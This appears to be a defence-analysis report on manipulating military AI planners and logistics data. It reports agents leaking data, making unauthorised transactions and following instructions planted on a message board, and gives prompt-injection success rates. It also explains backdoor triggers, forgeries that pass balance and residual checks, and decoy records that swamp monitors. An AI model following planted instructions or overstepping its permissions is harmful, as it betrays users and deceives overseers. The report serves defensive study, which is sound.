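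Agents also misuse tools when no attacker has planted misleading content. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in email, messaging, sales and other office software, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely, but the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, caused unintended outcomes such as data leaks or unauthorised transactions in 18.8 percent of cases, and Astra did so in 3.4 percent. When the models also received a policy on when to ask for the user's approval, the rates fell to 8.0 percent for Sol and 3.0 percent for Astra.

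OpenAI made these tasks difficult on purpose, so normal use should produce fewer errors. But an investigator who finds a strange order in a supply system would still have to consider that the agent may have made a mistake on its own.

Text from other agents can also mislead a language-model agent. In another OpenAI test, an agent doing a browsing task could reach a simulated message board containing instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. An attacker needed only the ability to post on the board. The user hadn't asked the agent to contact other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84 percent of runs and followed the instructions in 52 percent. Astra engaged in 27 percent and never followed the instructions. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52 percent isn't an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use.

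Military staffs are beginning to use agents that write reports. A Pentagon task force built one for officials working on the football World Cup, and the task force's lead said the agent cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk. If a logistics agent read such reports, a passage planted in the raw material could reach the logistics agent inside text from trusted software. The reporting agent might also drop the passage while summarising, which would stop the attack. Staff would have trouble telling which had happened unless each agent recorded the sources of its text.

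### The Army's warning about its own prototype

Connected software also needs access controls. The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control prototype (NGC2) links soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The defence company Anduril received $100 million to build it with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms, and claimed to have a version working in a field test eight weeks later.

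On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, a technology official who had to authorise the Army's NGC2 prototype, wrote in an internal memo: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". According to *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, he found that any authorised user could open every application and all data, regardless of clearance, and that the system kept no log of what users did. Some outside companies' applications had not been through an Army security assessment. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment. Chiulli also complained of "a rush to get capabilities into the system", as quoted in Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

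Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns during normal development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform, which doesn't contradict the memo's figures for other companies' applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the memo was part of a process for sorting and fixing such problems. A later version of the Reuters story, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025), reported Garciga's statement that the Army had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks, and that one application still had flaws.

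The memo assessed weaknesses, and published reports on it don't describe any intrusion or specify whether every user could change data as well as view it. If users could, one stolen account might have been enough to plant a document for an assistant to retrieve, and without logs nobody could have traced it.

The Army has since expanded the programme, choosing Anduril in June 2026 to lead NGC2's common data layer under a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. According to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), officials said that every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before use, and that scanning continues afterwards. If carried out as described, these checks would address much of the complaint about untested applications. But a code scan won't find a prompt injection, because the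 planted passage is in a document and the code itself may be sound.

### How often injections succeed

Developers now publish success rates for prompt injection, in which an attacker works through text that the model reads. Many of these rates come from tests by the security firm Gray Swan. The table includes results for older models from VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. It also includes results from two newer system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Opus 5, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces its main comparison. OpenAI's card covers Astra.

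| Model | Test | Success in one attempt | Success within several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10; 63% in 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, in Anthropic's card | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, in Anthropic's card | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 |
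| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, in Anthropic's card | — | 20.0% in 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, in OpenAI's card | — | 27.0% in 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, in OpenAI's card | — | 8.5% in 15 |

GPT-5.6 Sol has two different scores, so the two companies' results aren't directly comparable and don't establish that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra. Each card shows a large improvement over the company's previous model.

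An attack's success depends as much on the setting as on the model. The attacks that often succeeded against Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. But VentureBeat reported that an adaptive attacker succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8 in 7.03 percent of single coding attempts, or 2.09 percent with safeguards on. The Decoder reported that all attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios failed.

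Repeated attempts help the attacker, but less than they would if the attempts were independent. At a success rate of 4.7 percent per attempt, 100 independent attempts on Opus 4.5 would have a 99 percent chance of at least one success. The measured figure was 63 percent, probably because attacks almost never worked on some tasks and quickly succeeded on others. An adversary who can message a supply office every day can make many attempts, though David C notes that failed tool calls could expose the attacker to anyone watching for them.

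OpenAI's own automated attacks succeeded less often. Planted text redirected GPT-5.6 Sol in 3.77 percent of cases, and direct attacks by the user worked in about 0.05 percent, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenAI reports that planted text redirected Astra in 0.21 percent of cases. It used the same automated approach to train the model to resist attacks, so Gray Swan's result is probably a better guide to attacks the model wasn't trained on.

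These figures only loosely describe the models available to GenAI.mil's users. ChatGPT joined the service on 31 August 2026 after months of security testing, according to Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). OpenAI released Astra three days later, so Sol's results may be closer to what the service offered at first. VentureBeat found no absolute success rates in Google's card for Gemini 3. Claude has the lowest published rates here, but the Pentagon has ordered its removal, and Anthropic is still in court contesting its designation as a supply chain risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026).

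These results all come from coding, browsing, tool use and office work. Gray Swan's attacks are designed to make an agent steal or destroy data, compromise a system or move money, and a tester can check whether it did. A planted passage that moves a target from third place to first, or removes a warning from a supply brief, is harder to score because experts might disagree about the right ranking. A model that refuses to send files to a stranger may still let a document influence which shortage it lists first. The published rates don't measure this influence, and they could be too high or too low for planning tasks.

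### A correct database and a wrong screen

A screen can also mislead staff by leaving out something they need, even when every record is accurate and no document contains an instruction. The ranked list that Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine shows each target's confidence level and sources. An intruder could hide either one without altering any records, and a designer could do the same to simplify the page.

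A map that shows a launcher's position without the time it was recorded can mislead the planner. If the position dates from 06:00 and the launcher can travel at 30 kilometres an hour, it could be 90 kilometres away by 09:00. If the map hides the source of each report, three copies of one ship's broadcast can look like three independent sightings.

A screen can also mislead staff by showing an estimate without its range. A forecaster might estimate that a battery will need 400 shells, with a likely range of 250 to 700. An officer who sees only the 400 will probably send about 400, while one who sees the range might send 600 to be safe. Rankings can hide uncertainty in the same way. If a screen ranks a target that scores 7.6 above one that scores 7.5, but the scores are uncertain by a whole point, that order is nearly as likely to be wrong as right.

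Changed defaults may be the hardest of these to notice. Suppose a stock screen normally counts only shells on the shelf, and a battery that fires 100 a day has 300. If someone changes the default to include 600 shells on order, the officer sees 900, or nine days of supply, but the battery will run out in three days unless the order arrives. Both totals are correct under their own definitions, so an integrity check on the stock records would find nothing. The attacker may need only permission to edit a shared layout, which administrators might grant more freely than permission to edit stock records. A software update could make the same change by accident, and without a log of who changed the setting, it would be hard to tell an accident from an attack.

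In the scenario by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, new intelligence shows that a target is about to move, and an analyst asks for strike options using only aircraft already nearby. The system offers a plan, notes that the available munition has a larger blast radius, and updates the estimate of civilian harm. If the screen puts that note in a collapsed panel and nobody opens it, the commander may approve the new plan with the old estimate in mind.

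A chat answer is also a display, and it usually shows less than a map or table. The model may cite a genuine field report but omit its date or the word "unconfirmed". Unless the officer opens a link to the report, a statement that a bridge is open looks the same whether the report is an hour old or a week old.

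## Why might a planning staff fail to notice?

No case of hostile tampering with a military AI planner is widely known. Hershkovitz's memorandum on data poisoning is meant to present real cases, but it includes none that involved a military planner. The NSA and its partners report that Russian intruders stole shipping records, but not that the intruders changed any. No evidence has emerged that the false warship tracks reached planning software. Less prominent sources or classified files may document cases.

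The lack of publicly reported attacks is weak evidence that planners are safe. A staff that comes across a forged stock figure will normally take it for an error, correct it and carry on. The forgery would become public only if somebody suspected it, had the logs to prove it and had permission to publish. There may also have been few attempts, because armies have relied heavily on such software for only a few years.

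Two errors from 2026 show how far false or missing information can spread, even though no public account attributes either one to tampering or concealment.

### The cargo that wasn't nuclear

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the episode in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

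An analyst in a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot drew on classified intercepts and public information and misidentified the cargo, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, which summarises CNN's account. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into an intelligence report, and sent it out. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the report as "formatted like any other", and commanders treated it as accurate. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air.

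Officials then looked more closely at the report, discovered that a chatbot had produced its conclusion, and called off the operation. The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts with catching the mistake. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* adds that the reviewers went back to the original data and found inconsistencies in how the cargo had been identified. Nobody has explained publicly what prompted them to look, so it is unclear whether this was a routine check before any boarding, which should catch the next such error, or one person's doubt, in which case the next error may get through.

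CNN relied on four anonymous sources and couldn't establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) points out that CNN also didn't specify what the ship was really carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that there is no information on which checks the intelligence report went through or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had added its own interpretation. One source claimed that the report "almost started a war", but nobody knows how China would have reacted to a boarding. News outlets in several countries repeated CNN's story, but they added no evidence beyond the original four sources.

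On this account, the episode was an ordinary hallucination, in which a language model confidently states something false. An attack could have looked much the same. If an adversary had planted a web page about the ship and the chatbot had retrieved it, the analyst would have seen an equally fluent answer, and commanders would have received a report that looked just as normal. A reviewer who returned to the manifest would have found the same mismatch and might well have blamed a hallucination, particularly since one of CNN's sources said that similar ones had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. An investigator would need a record of what the chatbot had retrieved to tell an attack from a hallucination.

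The formatting probably did much to mislead the staff. Readers of a standard intelligence report assume that an analyst has weighed the sources, because until recently somebody had to do that before the report could be written. Software can now produce a report in the same format even if nobody has weighed the sources.

### The email the carrier's employee didn't see

In late May 2026, UPS was carrying a cockpit canopy and a weapons-bay door from an Australian F-35 fighter to San Francisco for inspection and possible repair or disposal. American export rules prohibited sending the parts through certain places, including Hong Kong. They went through Hong Kong anyway, and the Chinese government took possession of them.

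Bloomberg's first sources could not explain why the F-35 parts were diverted to Hong Kong, and it was unclear whether anyone had intended it, according to The Straits Times' *China is holding sensitive F-35 parts diverted to Hong Kong*. Tom's Hardware's *China allegedly intercepted UPS-shipped F-35 parts after employee missed email warning* summarises an explanation that other unnamed sources later gave Bloomberg. DSV, a freight forwarder, had emailed UPS that the export rules applied. The UPS agent reportedly never saw the email, perhaps because it went through a different IT system from the one the agent used. The shipment had left Australia late, and the agent chose Hong Kong to save time. Neither company commented.

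People disagree about how much China gained. Bloomberg's sources said that both parts had a radar-absorbing coating, whereas Australia's defence minister, quoted in CNBC's *China possesses F-35 components that were “inexplicably diverted to Hong Kong”* (2026), understood that the shipment held no sensitive parts. The diversion was reportedly an ordinary error, but the State Department is investigating, and Senator Kevin Cramer has asked whether China planned the interception, according to UA.News' *Bloomberg: China obtained F-35 parts due to UPS error*. The published accounts don't explain how anyone first noticed the diversion. The public learned of it in September, more than three months later.

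None of these accounts mentions an AI planner, but an optimiser set to minimise delay would have picked Hong Kong for the same reason the agent did if its list of routes omitted the restriction. Every record on the agent's screen may have been true. An adversary who blocked one such email would not have to falsify anything, and an integrity check on the shipping records would find nothing wrong.

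Missing information is harder to catch than false information, because a reviewer has nothing to look at. The reviewers in the ship case could compare a claim with its source, while the UPS agent would have had to consider whether there was a message somewhere else. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports a more serious omission, in which the military missed a note identifying one of its targets as a school. According to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, two House Democrats have cited a strike on an Iranian elementary school, apparently the same one, as an example of AI misuse and said it killed 123 children. The reported failure is an oversight, not tampering, and these accounts don't establish how much AI contributed to it.

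### Books that balance

Suppose a depot starts the week with 500 shells, receives 200 and issues 150, leaving 550. If someone records 250 issued and 450 in stock, the books still balance, because 500 + 200 − 250 = 450, but the depot has 100 more shells than its records show. A planner using those records may send the depot a load that another depot needed more, and a forecaster will count 250 shells drawn that week instead of 150.

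Repeating the sum won't expose the fraud. The check asks whether

opening stock + receipts − issues − closing stock = 0

The forger has raised issues by 100 and lowered closing stock by 100. These changes add −100 and +100 to the left-hand side, so it stays at zero. Any false changes that cancel out this way will pass.

A 2009 conference paper, *False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids*, is the usual source for the general form of this result, and *Data Framing Attack on State Estimation* (2013) cites it among earlier work. The operators of an electricity network can't measure everything directly, so they estimate the network's condition x from a large number of meter readings z. In the simplest model,

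z = Hx + e

where H describes how the network is connected and e stands for small measurement errors. Software finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best, then calculates the residual ‖z − Hx̂‖, the part of the readings that the estimate can't explain. A broken meter disagrees with its neighbours and produces a large residual, which sets off an alarm.

Now suppose an attacker adds Hc to the readings, where c is any false change in the network's condition. The readings become H(x + c) + e, the best-fitting estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the residual comes out exactly as before:

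(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The false readings describe a state the network could be in but isn't, so checks based on residuals have what the review *Vulnerabilities of Smart Grid State Estimation against False Data Injection Attack* (2014) calls a proven weakness. The proof assumes a linear model of the network, although the review also covers work on more realistic models. The attacker has to know how the network's state determines its meter readings and be able to alter every reading that the false state would change, which may be a lot of meters.

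The depot's forger faces the same problem if the units that drew the shells keep their own books, because each independent record adds another equation that the false entries must satisfy. The units' receipts will add up to 150, not 250, so the forger has to alter those too, and then the units' stock figures. A physical count would find 550 shells where the depot's books show 450.

Connected software can add or remove such equations. If a database compares the depot's issues with the units' receipts, it makes forgery harder. But if it calculates closing stock from the other three entries, the forger only has to change the issues, and the software will produce a matching stock figure. A database that fills in the units' receipts from the depot's issues would even copy the false number into the records that might have contradicted it.

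Figures that agree can also mislead over time, since a forger who shifts them slowly can bring a monitor's forecast along with them.

### A million missing parts

When inventory records don't match the stock, the reason is usually a mistake. A 2023 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, put the number of F-35 parts lost in five years at over 1 million, according to The Week's *China reportedly holds F-35 parts diverted to Hong Kong*. That is about 550 a day. The total doesn't show where the parts went. Some may be on a shelf under the wrong number, and others may have been scrapped without paperwork or stolen. If an adversary had caused a few of the losses, they would be in the same total. Nothing in the figure suggests tampering, but the cause is best treated as unknown.

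An adversary who made another ten parts a day disappear from the records would be very hard to spot at first. If losses varied only by chance around 550 a day, a typical day would be about 23 above or below that average, so nobody would notice ten more. Over a month, the extra 300 would be more than twice the normal chance variation, and a careful auditor might become suspicious. Real losses surely vary more than that because of inspections, deployments and changes of contractor, so the auditor would need longer still. If an adversary instead removed a single scarce part just before a squadron deployed, the change would not show up in the total at all.

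Staff who often see errors in records also learn to assume that any false record is a mistake. Suppose an enemy forged one in every 200 false records (an invented figure). A clerk who treats them all as honest mistakes will be right 99.5 percent of the time and will never catch a forger. This is reasonable for each clerk, because tracing a record takes time and will rarely reveal a forgery, but if every clerk does it, nobody in the army is looking for forgeries.

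Bad records offer some accidental protection. Staff who distrust the figures tend to phone the unit, send someone to count, or keep a larger reserve. An adversary also has more trouble predicting how a planner will respond to one false entry if half the other entries are wrong too. Cleaner data would leave fewer errors for a forgery to hide among, but staff would probably stop making many of those phone calls. Cleaner data still seems better on balance, because poor records cause problems every day, whether or not an adversary has altered them, but it is worth continuing to phone units even as the records improve.

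### Nine real alarms among 109

An army can use software to look for false records, but someone has to investigate its alarms. Suppose that 10 records in 10,000 are false, and that the software catches 90 percent of them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest ones. It will raise 9 correct alarms and about 100 mistaken ones. A staff with time to investigate 40 of those 109, chosen at random, will find about 3 of the 10 false records.

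The monitor catches 90 percent of false records and correctly clears 99 percent of genuine ones. But only one record in 1,000 is false, so false alarms outnumber real ones by about 11 to 1. The table shows the effect of changing one factor at a time.

| Case | Alarms | Real alarms | False records found in 40 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 1% mistaken alarms | 109 | 9 | 3.3 |
| 99% detection, 1% mistaken alarms | 110 | 9.9 | 3.6 |
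| 90% detection, 0.2% mistaken alarms | 29 | 9 | 9 (all alarms checked) |
| First case, plus 50 decoy errors | 159 | 9 | 2.3 |

Raising a monitor's detection rate from 90 to 99 percent hardly increases the number of false records the staff find. Cutting false alarms to a fifth nearly triples that number, because the staff can then check every alarm. A buyer who asks a vendor only what share of attacks a monitor catches therefore misses the more important figure, which is how many false alarms it raises.

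In the last row, the adversary plants 50 odd-looking but harmless records to waste the staff's time. A checker who finds a batch of strange entries from one account may realise that somebody is tampering, so entries that resemble common typing mistakes would be safer for the adversary.

Instead of checking alarms at random, staff could start with those that involve scarce ammunition or an imminent convoy. If the adversary's entries are concentrated there, staff will find more than three of them. Otherwise they will have investigated around 37 alarms with innocent causes to find three, and the checker is likely to be spending less time on each alarm by the thirtieth.

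The arithmetic also depends on investigators recognising a false record when they see one, and they may not if the books balance. An investigator who opens the flagged entry of 250 shells issued and finds that the column totals agree may dismiss the alarm as false.

### How readily people follow the machine

Whether a planning staff notices manipulation depends on how much they trust the software. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. People show it when they act on bad advice or do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. Its opposite is algorithm aversion, the habit of rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that the machine would do better.

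*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for both distrust of AI and over-reliance on it among 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft in a national-security scenario and could change their answers after getting advice. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

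Those participants were civilians. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the same experiment, run in May 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. After five practice rounds, each participant did ten tasks. In each, they had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail, some of which were hidden. A supposed teammate, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing, then recommended an answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, and in about one task in nine there was none.

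The cadets changed their answers after 14 percent of recommendations, and the civilians after 23 percent. Participants were most likely to switch when the adviser was a well-tested algorithm and least likely when it was a barely tested human. Among the young civilians, however, the differences between advisers were not statistically significant. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in AI was better calibrated and suggest that military education may be part of the reason, though they acknowledge they can't prove it.

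Much of the gap between how often cadets and civilians changed their answers could come from skill at recognising aircraft rather than attitudes to machines. During practice, the cadets got 77 percent right and the civilians 52 percent, barely better than chance. People who are right more often have less reason to change an answer. If the advice were correct half the time and people switched only when correct advice contradicted a wrong answer, the cadets would change 11.5 percent of their answers at their practice accuracy, and the civilians 24 percent. The observed rates were close to this, at 14 and 23 percent. However, the main tasks were harder than practice, and the similar rates don't show that people switched in the right cases.

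The groups also differed in makeup. 72 percent of the cadets were male, compared with 43 percent of the civilians, and 59 percent had a background in science or engineering, compared with 36 percent. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap doesn't matter because identifying an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology, though they accept that newer AI tools account for some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI. The cadets' stated opinions were cautious too. When asked whether AI is more accurate than people, more cadets disagreed than agreed, by about 7 percentage points, while more civilians agreed than disagreed, by about 27.

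This seems at odds with CNN's reporting on the ship case. Several sources told CNN that younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'*. Both could be true, because the cadets looked cautious compared with civilians their own age, and nobody compared them with experienced officers. The cadets could also see a picture of the aircraft and had already committed to an answer, whereas an analyst who asks a chatbot what a cargo manifest means may not have formed an opinion yet.

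The adviser in this experiment was wrong half the time, but an adversary would prefer a planner that is right for months and wrong once. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera (2016), who reported that people consistently made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. A targeted poisoning attack leaves nearly all of a model's answers intact, so the planner would keep the good record that leads people to stop checking.

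Too little trust in automated systems can also kill people. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. Horowitz and Kahn describe the opposite problem, too much trust, in two accidents that killed three people in 2003. Failures in the Patriot air-defence system's tracking and identification contributed to both accidents, and the units involved routinely left the automated settings on. All of these were ordinary errors, not tampering.

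An adversary could exploit distrust too. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people become warier of a system after it fails, even if it is normally reliable. After one exposed forgery, a staff might ignore correct warnings for weeks. The adversary would then benefit from the failed forgery, possibly more than if it had gone unnoticed.

### Speed, handovers and summaries

Some intelligence officials told CNN that AI puts analysts under pressure to produce reports faster. A source quoted by Outlook India said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster". US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, or about 340 a day. At that pace, if it takes 20 minutes to compare a target with its original sources, checking every target would take about 114 hours of work a day, or 14 analysts on eight-hour shifts.

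Checking is possible at this tempo, since an army could find 14 analysts. But a targeting team of 20, like the one the 18th Airborne Corps had in 2022, would have hardly anyone left for its other work. The checks disappear when a command uses the software both to strike faster and to cut staff. Expertise is also scarce. The Decoder reports that Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, described targeting as a career field that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and said that even in 2017 he could barely find people for those jobs. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

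Speed also shortens the time in which anybody can change their mind. A boarding at sea takes time to prepare, and officials used some of that time to reread the report. The Army's software sends artillery fire orders on automatically after approval, which may leave no time for that.

The effect of shift changes is harder to judge. The West Point experiment tested people individually, in a session that took a median of 12 minutes, so it didn't measure what happens when one team hands over to another. Doubts are easily lost during a handover. The outgoing analyst may know that a sighting rests on a single source, but if he doesn't write that down, the incoming analyst sees only the sighting. Suppose a caveat has a 90 percent chance of being passed on at each handover. With three shifts a day, a 72-hour planning cycle contains eight handovers, so the caveat would have only a 43 percent chance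 of reaching the last shift.

But a new shift also brings in people who haven't committed to the conclusion. The reviewers who stopped the boarding had not written the report. An incoming team could provide a similar check if it reopened a few sources instead of reading only the handover notes. Whether shift changes help or harm therefore depends mostly on how a staff handles them. The risk is greatest when a language model writes the notes, because it has no access to doubts that analysts didn't write down.

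Repeated summarising looks like the greater danger because each summary can drop a caveat. In the ship case, the analyst used AI to interpret the records and again to write up the interpretation. By the second step, a guess about cargo had become a finding in a formal document, and readers had to investigate before they learned that a chatbot was involved. In a headquarters, the same finding might pass from the report into a daily brief, then a slide, then a spoken summary for the commander. Words such as "possibly" and "unconfirmed" are easy to cut to save space. If each of the three summaries kept the caveat 80 percent of the time, the caveat would reach the commander about half the time.

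The published facts don't show how much of the ship error was due to haste and how much to summarising. A patient analyst might also have trusted the chatbot, and a plain statement in the report of where its conclusion came from might have stopped even a hurried one. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that intelligence experts told CNN the US government has no single standard for verifying what these tools produce, so the recipients couldn't assume that someone had already checked the conclusion. One office may trace every claim to its source while another only corrects the spelling, and their reports can look identical.

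The ship report also made a startling claim, which gave people a reason to check it before acting. A forged record that understates one unit's ammunition use by a tenth would pass through the same summaries and handovers without giving anyone a reason to check, and the staff might first hear of the problem from the unit.

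## Which technical defences exist, and how well do they work?

Software can check incoming records for false data, and engineers can build planners that a single false record barely affects. Most of these defences come from civilian computing, where researchers tested them on photographs, spam and malware, so how well they would protect a military planner is mostly a matter of inference.

### Signatures, histories and format checks

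To sign a stock report, an artillery battery's computer calculates a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one digit of the report. It then uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature, which the depot's software checks with a matching public key. If an intruder changes the reported daily use from 100 shells to 90 on the way to the depot, the check fails.

A digital signature shows whose key signed a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the record is true. If a clerk at the battery typed a false figure, or an intruder used the clerk's key to sign one, the signature will still be valid.

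Digital signatures would block some of the easiest forgeries. An intruder in a transport coordinator's email account would have trouble passing off a false manifest if recipients rejected unsigned ones and the coordinator kept the signing key on a separate card. The difficulty is mostly administrative, because someone has to issue keys to every unit and supplier and quickly cancel lost ones. The Pentagon has contracts with more than 100,000 companies, so many records would probably arrive unsigned for years. Signatures do little to protect an office that has to accept unsigned records.

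An intruder could also delete a signed report or resend an old one. Including a date and a sequence number in each report would expose both. For example, the depot would notice if report 41 followed report 39.

The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with five other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, recommends signing the original data and every later revision. It also recommends keeping provenance, the record of where the data came from and who changed it, in a signed ledger that people can add to but not edit. In a typical design, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so anyone who rewrites an old entry has to rewrite all the later ones. Developers should check the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, they should abort the run and audit the data.

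Such a ledger could show that three databases had copied one ship's broadcast, or which pages a chatbot had retrieved before it answered. But its reliability depends on the accuracy of the first entry, and according to the NSA guidance, provenance labels on media don't establish whether the content is true.

Hashes also protect image collections that consist of lists of web links. The owner of a linked site may let its domain name expire, and whoever buys the name can replace the pictures. According to the guidance, about $1,000 often buys enough control of a collection to poison it effectively, and $60 can be enough. An inexpensive defence is for the compiler of the list to publish a hash of each picture and for developers to discard any download that doesn't match. Hashes can't help if a picture was already false when the compiler listed it.

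Text crawled from the open web has no original version to compare it with. The NSA guidance suggests checking whether sources agree instead, for example by trusting an image's caption only if it appears on many websites, so that an adversary would have to corrupt many sites. A similar rule for text would work poorly against the Pravda network, which already runs about 150 sites, unless the developer recognised them as one source.

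Format checks require even fewer resources than hashes. They can catch absurd orders and ordinary errors, such as a feed that switches from miles to kilometres, but not a false figure that is plausible and in the right units. An office could narrow the permitted range to exclude a false report of 90 shells a day, but it would then also reject genuine reports from quiet days.

### Screening the training data

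Screening is meant to remove poisoned records before training, and it relies on their looking different from clean ones. The US standards institute NIST's current taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) describes an early method that adds each record to the training set in turn and excludes it if the model becomes less accurate. This may be feasible for a small supply-forecasting model, but testing every document this way would be infeasible for a language model. The result also depends on the test cases, so a record that spoils the forecast for one scarce gun barrel will pass if the tests don't include that barrel.

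According to NIST, screening works better when the attacker controls a large share of the data and worse when the attack is stealthy. It therefore suits the vehicle detectors, where 20 percent of the images were false, much better than the language models corrupted by 250 documents. An attacker who knows the screening method can also choose records that resemble genuine ones, though each record then has a weaker effect.

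NIST calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against" and cites an impossibility result for defences against attacks on one subgroup of the data. In a supply office's data, that subgroup might be every record for one type of gun.

Research cited by NIST showed that software can't distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the training data without some assumption about the attack. Suppose one brigade paints a white stripe on its trucks and on nothing else. A detector that learns to associate the stripe with trucks is right about its training images. If an adversary adds the stripe to pictures of tanks and labels them as trucks, the detector learns the same association.

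Practical tools therefore make assumptions. Some try to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model, and generally assume that the trigger is a fixed pattern. Others train a second model to recognise poisoned ones, which can require thousands of practice models. Hershkovitz judges that methods for repairing a trained model are immature and costly, and concludes that no single layer of defence can reliably prevent poisoning.

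The NSA guidance also suggests adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples, if there are only a few of them. Experiments by Souly and colleagues, published later that year, cast doubt on this for language models, because the attacks worked almost as well when there was far more clean data. Further training on clean data may still help repair a model after it has been poisoned.

In robust fitting, the training process selects which records to use, as in the 2018 regression defence, and it can discard records from the first days of an offensive along with the forgeries. Differential privacy, another option in the taxonomy, limits how much any single record can influence the finished model. It doesn't require identifying the false records, but it usually makes the model less accurate. The loss could be greatest in rare conditions such as heavy fighting, because few records describe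 them.

### A guarantee by majority vote

Some defences come with a mathematical proof. NIST names Deep Partition Aggregation, which divides the training data into separate groups, trains one model on each, and takes a vote among the models. Each false record belongs to only one group, so it can corrupt only one model's vote.

Suppose the leading answer gets n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂. Each false record can at worst move one vote from the leader to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The leader is therefore certain to win despite r false records if

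n₁ − n₂ > 2r

If 18 of 25 models answer "tank" and 7 answer "truck", the answer can withstand five false records, because five changed votes would still leave "tank" ahead by 13 to 12. A sixth could reverse the result.

The proof assumes that each record is assigned to a group based on that record alone, so that adding one record doesn't move the others. Each model's training must also depend only on its own group. Altering an existing record counts as two changes because it may move the record from one group to another. The guarantee doesn't cover a backdoor in a pretrained detector that all 25 models start from, because the backdoor reaches every model. It also doesn't cover false inputs given to the models once they are in use.

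Resisting many false records requires a lot of groups, even when every model agrees. The table applies the formula to the 1,456 vehicle images in the TNO study and to an imaginary army with 100,000 consumption records.

| Groups | False records tolerated if all models agree | Vehicle images per group | Consumption records per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12 | 58 | 4,000 |
| 101 | 50 | 14 | 990 |
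| 501 | 250 | 3 | 200 |

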